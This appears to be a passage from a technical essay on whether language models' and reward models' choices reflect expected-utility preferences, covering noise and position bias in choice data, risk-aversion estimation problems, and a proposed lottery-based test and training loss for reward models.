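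The strongest models' choices fit expected utility fairly well, but the remaining error can matter even when the correlation is strong. An error of 0.3 can reverse any choice between options whose scores differ by less than that. Part of the improvement over weak models may come from less noisy data. Weak models answer many questions almost at random, which makes the scores of both the lotteries and their outcomes unreliable.

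The frequencies also mix preference with a bias towards one position. When neither option clearly won, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, and found that averaging over the two orders made the scores predict new choices much better. But after averaging, a frequency of 75 per cent might mean that the model always picks x when it comes first and picks it half the time when it comes second. It isn't clear why a frequency produced this way should measure how much better x is.

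Most importantly for reward models, the test measures the stated preferences of finished language models, all from 2024 or earlier, rather than reward scores. Mazeika and colleagues warn against conflating a reward model trained on human feedback with a language model's own values. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about gambling, insurance and expected value, and experimenters can ask it about a lottery directly. If someone gave a reward model the text of a lottery, its score would measure how good that text is as a reply.

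### Criticism and later tests

Critics of *Utility Engineering* objected that consistent answers to multiple-choice questions don't show that a language model maximises anything. The paper includes some other evidence. For example, when asked in an open-ended question which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. These answers are still statements about choices, though, and the choices involve no risk.

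*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether the scores predict behaviour in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the scoring with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, such as lives saved in different countries. The scores predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average. This figure measures only how well the scores rank the outcomes.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the piece won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promise. Over 8,400 pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided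 comparisons, with a confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6.

The models could have done better work, because responses to prompts with an added plea for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons against responses to the same prompts without it. Promising to fund something harmful lowered the win rate to 40.5 per cent, so the models did respond to some consequences. The experiment is good evidence that stated preferences between outcomes don't act as incentives in ordinary writing tasks. It doesn't test whether the scores predict choices between lotteries, and they still might when a model answers direct questions.

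Two other papers look at risk more closely. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) evaluates language models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) starts from the fact that a language model picks each token with a probability proportional to the exponential of that token's logit, an internal number. If the model has to answer with a single token, its choices between two options therefore follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with logits as scores.

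This solves the counting problem for language models whose logits are available, because a researcher can read off a gap of 41.7 without waiting for a reply that occurs once in 10¹⁸ attempts. But the formula always holds for a single question, whatever the model prefers, so it can't show that the logits are utilities. They could be utilities only if an option kept its score when the wording, the label or the alternative changed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* finds that the models it studied are coherent about the economic content of a choice but less stable when economically irrelevant features change. Within those limits, it recovers interpretable attitudes to risk. Whether these attitudes persist when a model reasons before answering remains open.

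### What noisy choices reveal about risk

Asking about lotteries doesn't remove the problem of errors. Economists have long estimated people's attitudes to risk by adding random errors to expected utility, usually with the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model. These estimates can be badly misleading.

Suppose people choose between $10 for certain and an even chance of $22 or nothing. Let the utility of x dollars be

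u(x) = (1 − e^(−ax)) / a,

where a higher a means more aversion to risk. The first cent is worth about the same to everyone on this scale. The probability of taking the $10 is σ(u(10) − ½u(22)). The table describes five people by the certain amount that they would find exactly as good as the gamble.

| The gamble's worth to the person | Utility advantage of the $10 | Chance of taking the $10 |
|---|---|---|
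| $11.00 | −1.0 | 27% |
| $9.33 | 0.5 | 62% |
| $5.88 | 1.9 | 87% |
| $0.69 | 0.5 | 62% |
| $0.14 | 0.1 | 52% |

The last person would accept 14 cents in place of the gamble, yet the model predicts that they will turn down a certain $10 almost half the time. Their utility flattens out so quickly that $10 and $22 are worth nearly the same to them as one dollar. The differences in utility all become small, and errors of a fixed size outweigh them. Someone who observes a frequency of 62 per cent can't tell whether a person is nearly neutral about risk or extremely averse to it.

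The economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in 2018 that this happens in the standard models with added errors. Beyond some level, making a person more averse to risk makes the model predict more risky choices. They recommended putting the randomness in the attitude to risk instead, so that a person draws a value of a for each choice and then chooses without error. In 2011 Nathaniel Wilcox had proposed another remedy, which divides the difference in utility by the range of utilities in the choice. In this example, the range is u(22) − u(0), and the $10 then has an advantage of

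u(10)/u(22) − ½.

The first term is the risk utility of $10 on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $22 has utility 1. It always rises with a, so more cautious people take the $10 more often, as they should.

These models convert choice frequencies into distances differently, but they all imply that if the $10 and the gamble are equally good, people choose each half the time, provided their errors don't favour either option. Varying the gamble's probability until choices split evenly is therefore much safer than inferring a distance from a lopsided frequency. This isn't possible when people compare single replies, because there is no probability to vary.

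### A lottery test for reward models

A brief search turned up no published lottery test of a preference-trained reward model, though one wouldn't be difficult to run. None of the reward models described so far was trained on choices between lotteries.

For each of a few hundred factual prompts, the experimenters would write a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. The wrong answers should range from trivial slips to dangerous advice. The reward model would score all three replies, and the formula at the start of this section would turn the scores into a predicted threshold.

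People from the same population as the labellers then choose between an assistant that always abstains on questions like this and one that answers correctly, say, 95 times in 100 and otherwise gives the wrong answer shown. The experimenters vary the second assistant's success rate until choices split evenly, and the rate at which they do is the measured threshold. Four hundred choices at each success rate would give the share of people choosing each assistant to within about 5 percentage points, so a threshold of 0.95 is no harder to detect than one of 0.5.

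If the reward model's scores are risk utilities for these people, the predicted and measured thresholds should match for each prompt. A reward model could rank all the replies correctly and still fail this test completely. If the argument about saturation is right, most of the predicted thresholds will be close together, while the measured ones will be much higher for dangerous errors than for trivial ones.

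People's distortion of probabilities could also cause a mismatch, so the experimenters should repeat some choices with an even chance that the user closes the window before reading the reply, whichever assistant people pick. By the independence axiom, this shouldn't change anyone's choice. If many people switch, no set of scores can represent both sets of choices, and the experimenters shouldn't attribute the mismatch to the reward model alone. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes checks of this kind for AI systems, using their own answers to artificial choice problems and a penalty that is zero whenever some set of utilities and beliefs could explain the answers. Passing these checks wouldn't show that the utilities are the right ones, since a chatbot with a threshold of 0.05 can be as consistent as one with a threshold of 0.95.

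Developers could also train on such choices. The simplest method would keep the Bradley–Terry loss but replace each reply's score with a lottery's average score, minimising

−log σ( Σ p⁺(y) r(x, y) − Σ p⁻(y) r(x, y) ),

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities in the chosen and rejected lotteries. Without errors, enough choices of this type would determine the scores up to a zero and a unit, by the theorem of Skalse and colleagues. With errors, the results on human choice suggest concentrating the questions near ties, where the shape of the errors matters least.

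Lotteries that mix prompts could give all prompts a common unit as well. Take the two models from the last section, one with the better answer about a dose and the other with the better birthday poem. If the next prompt is the medical one with probability q and the poem otherwise, the first model is better when

q · (gap for the dose) > (1 − q) · (gap for the poem).

A developer who is indifferent at q = 1 per cent values the better dose 99 times as much as the better poem. Unlike willingness to pay, this method doesn't assume that utility is linear in money. But it requires people to judge small probabilities well, and they tend to overweight them. If a mistake were a million times worse than a dull poem, the developer would be indifferent at a q of about one in a million, where people's answers are least reliable.
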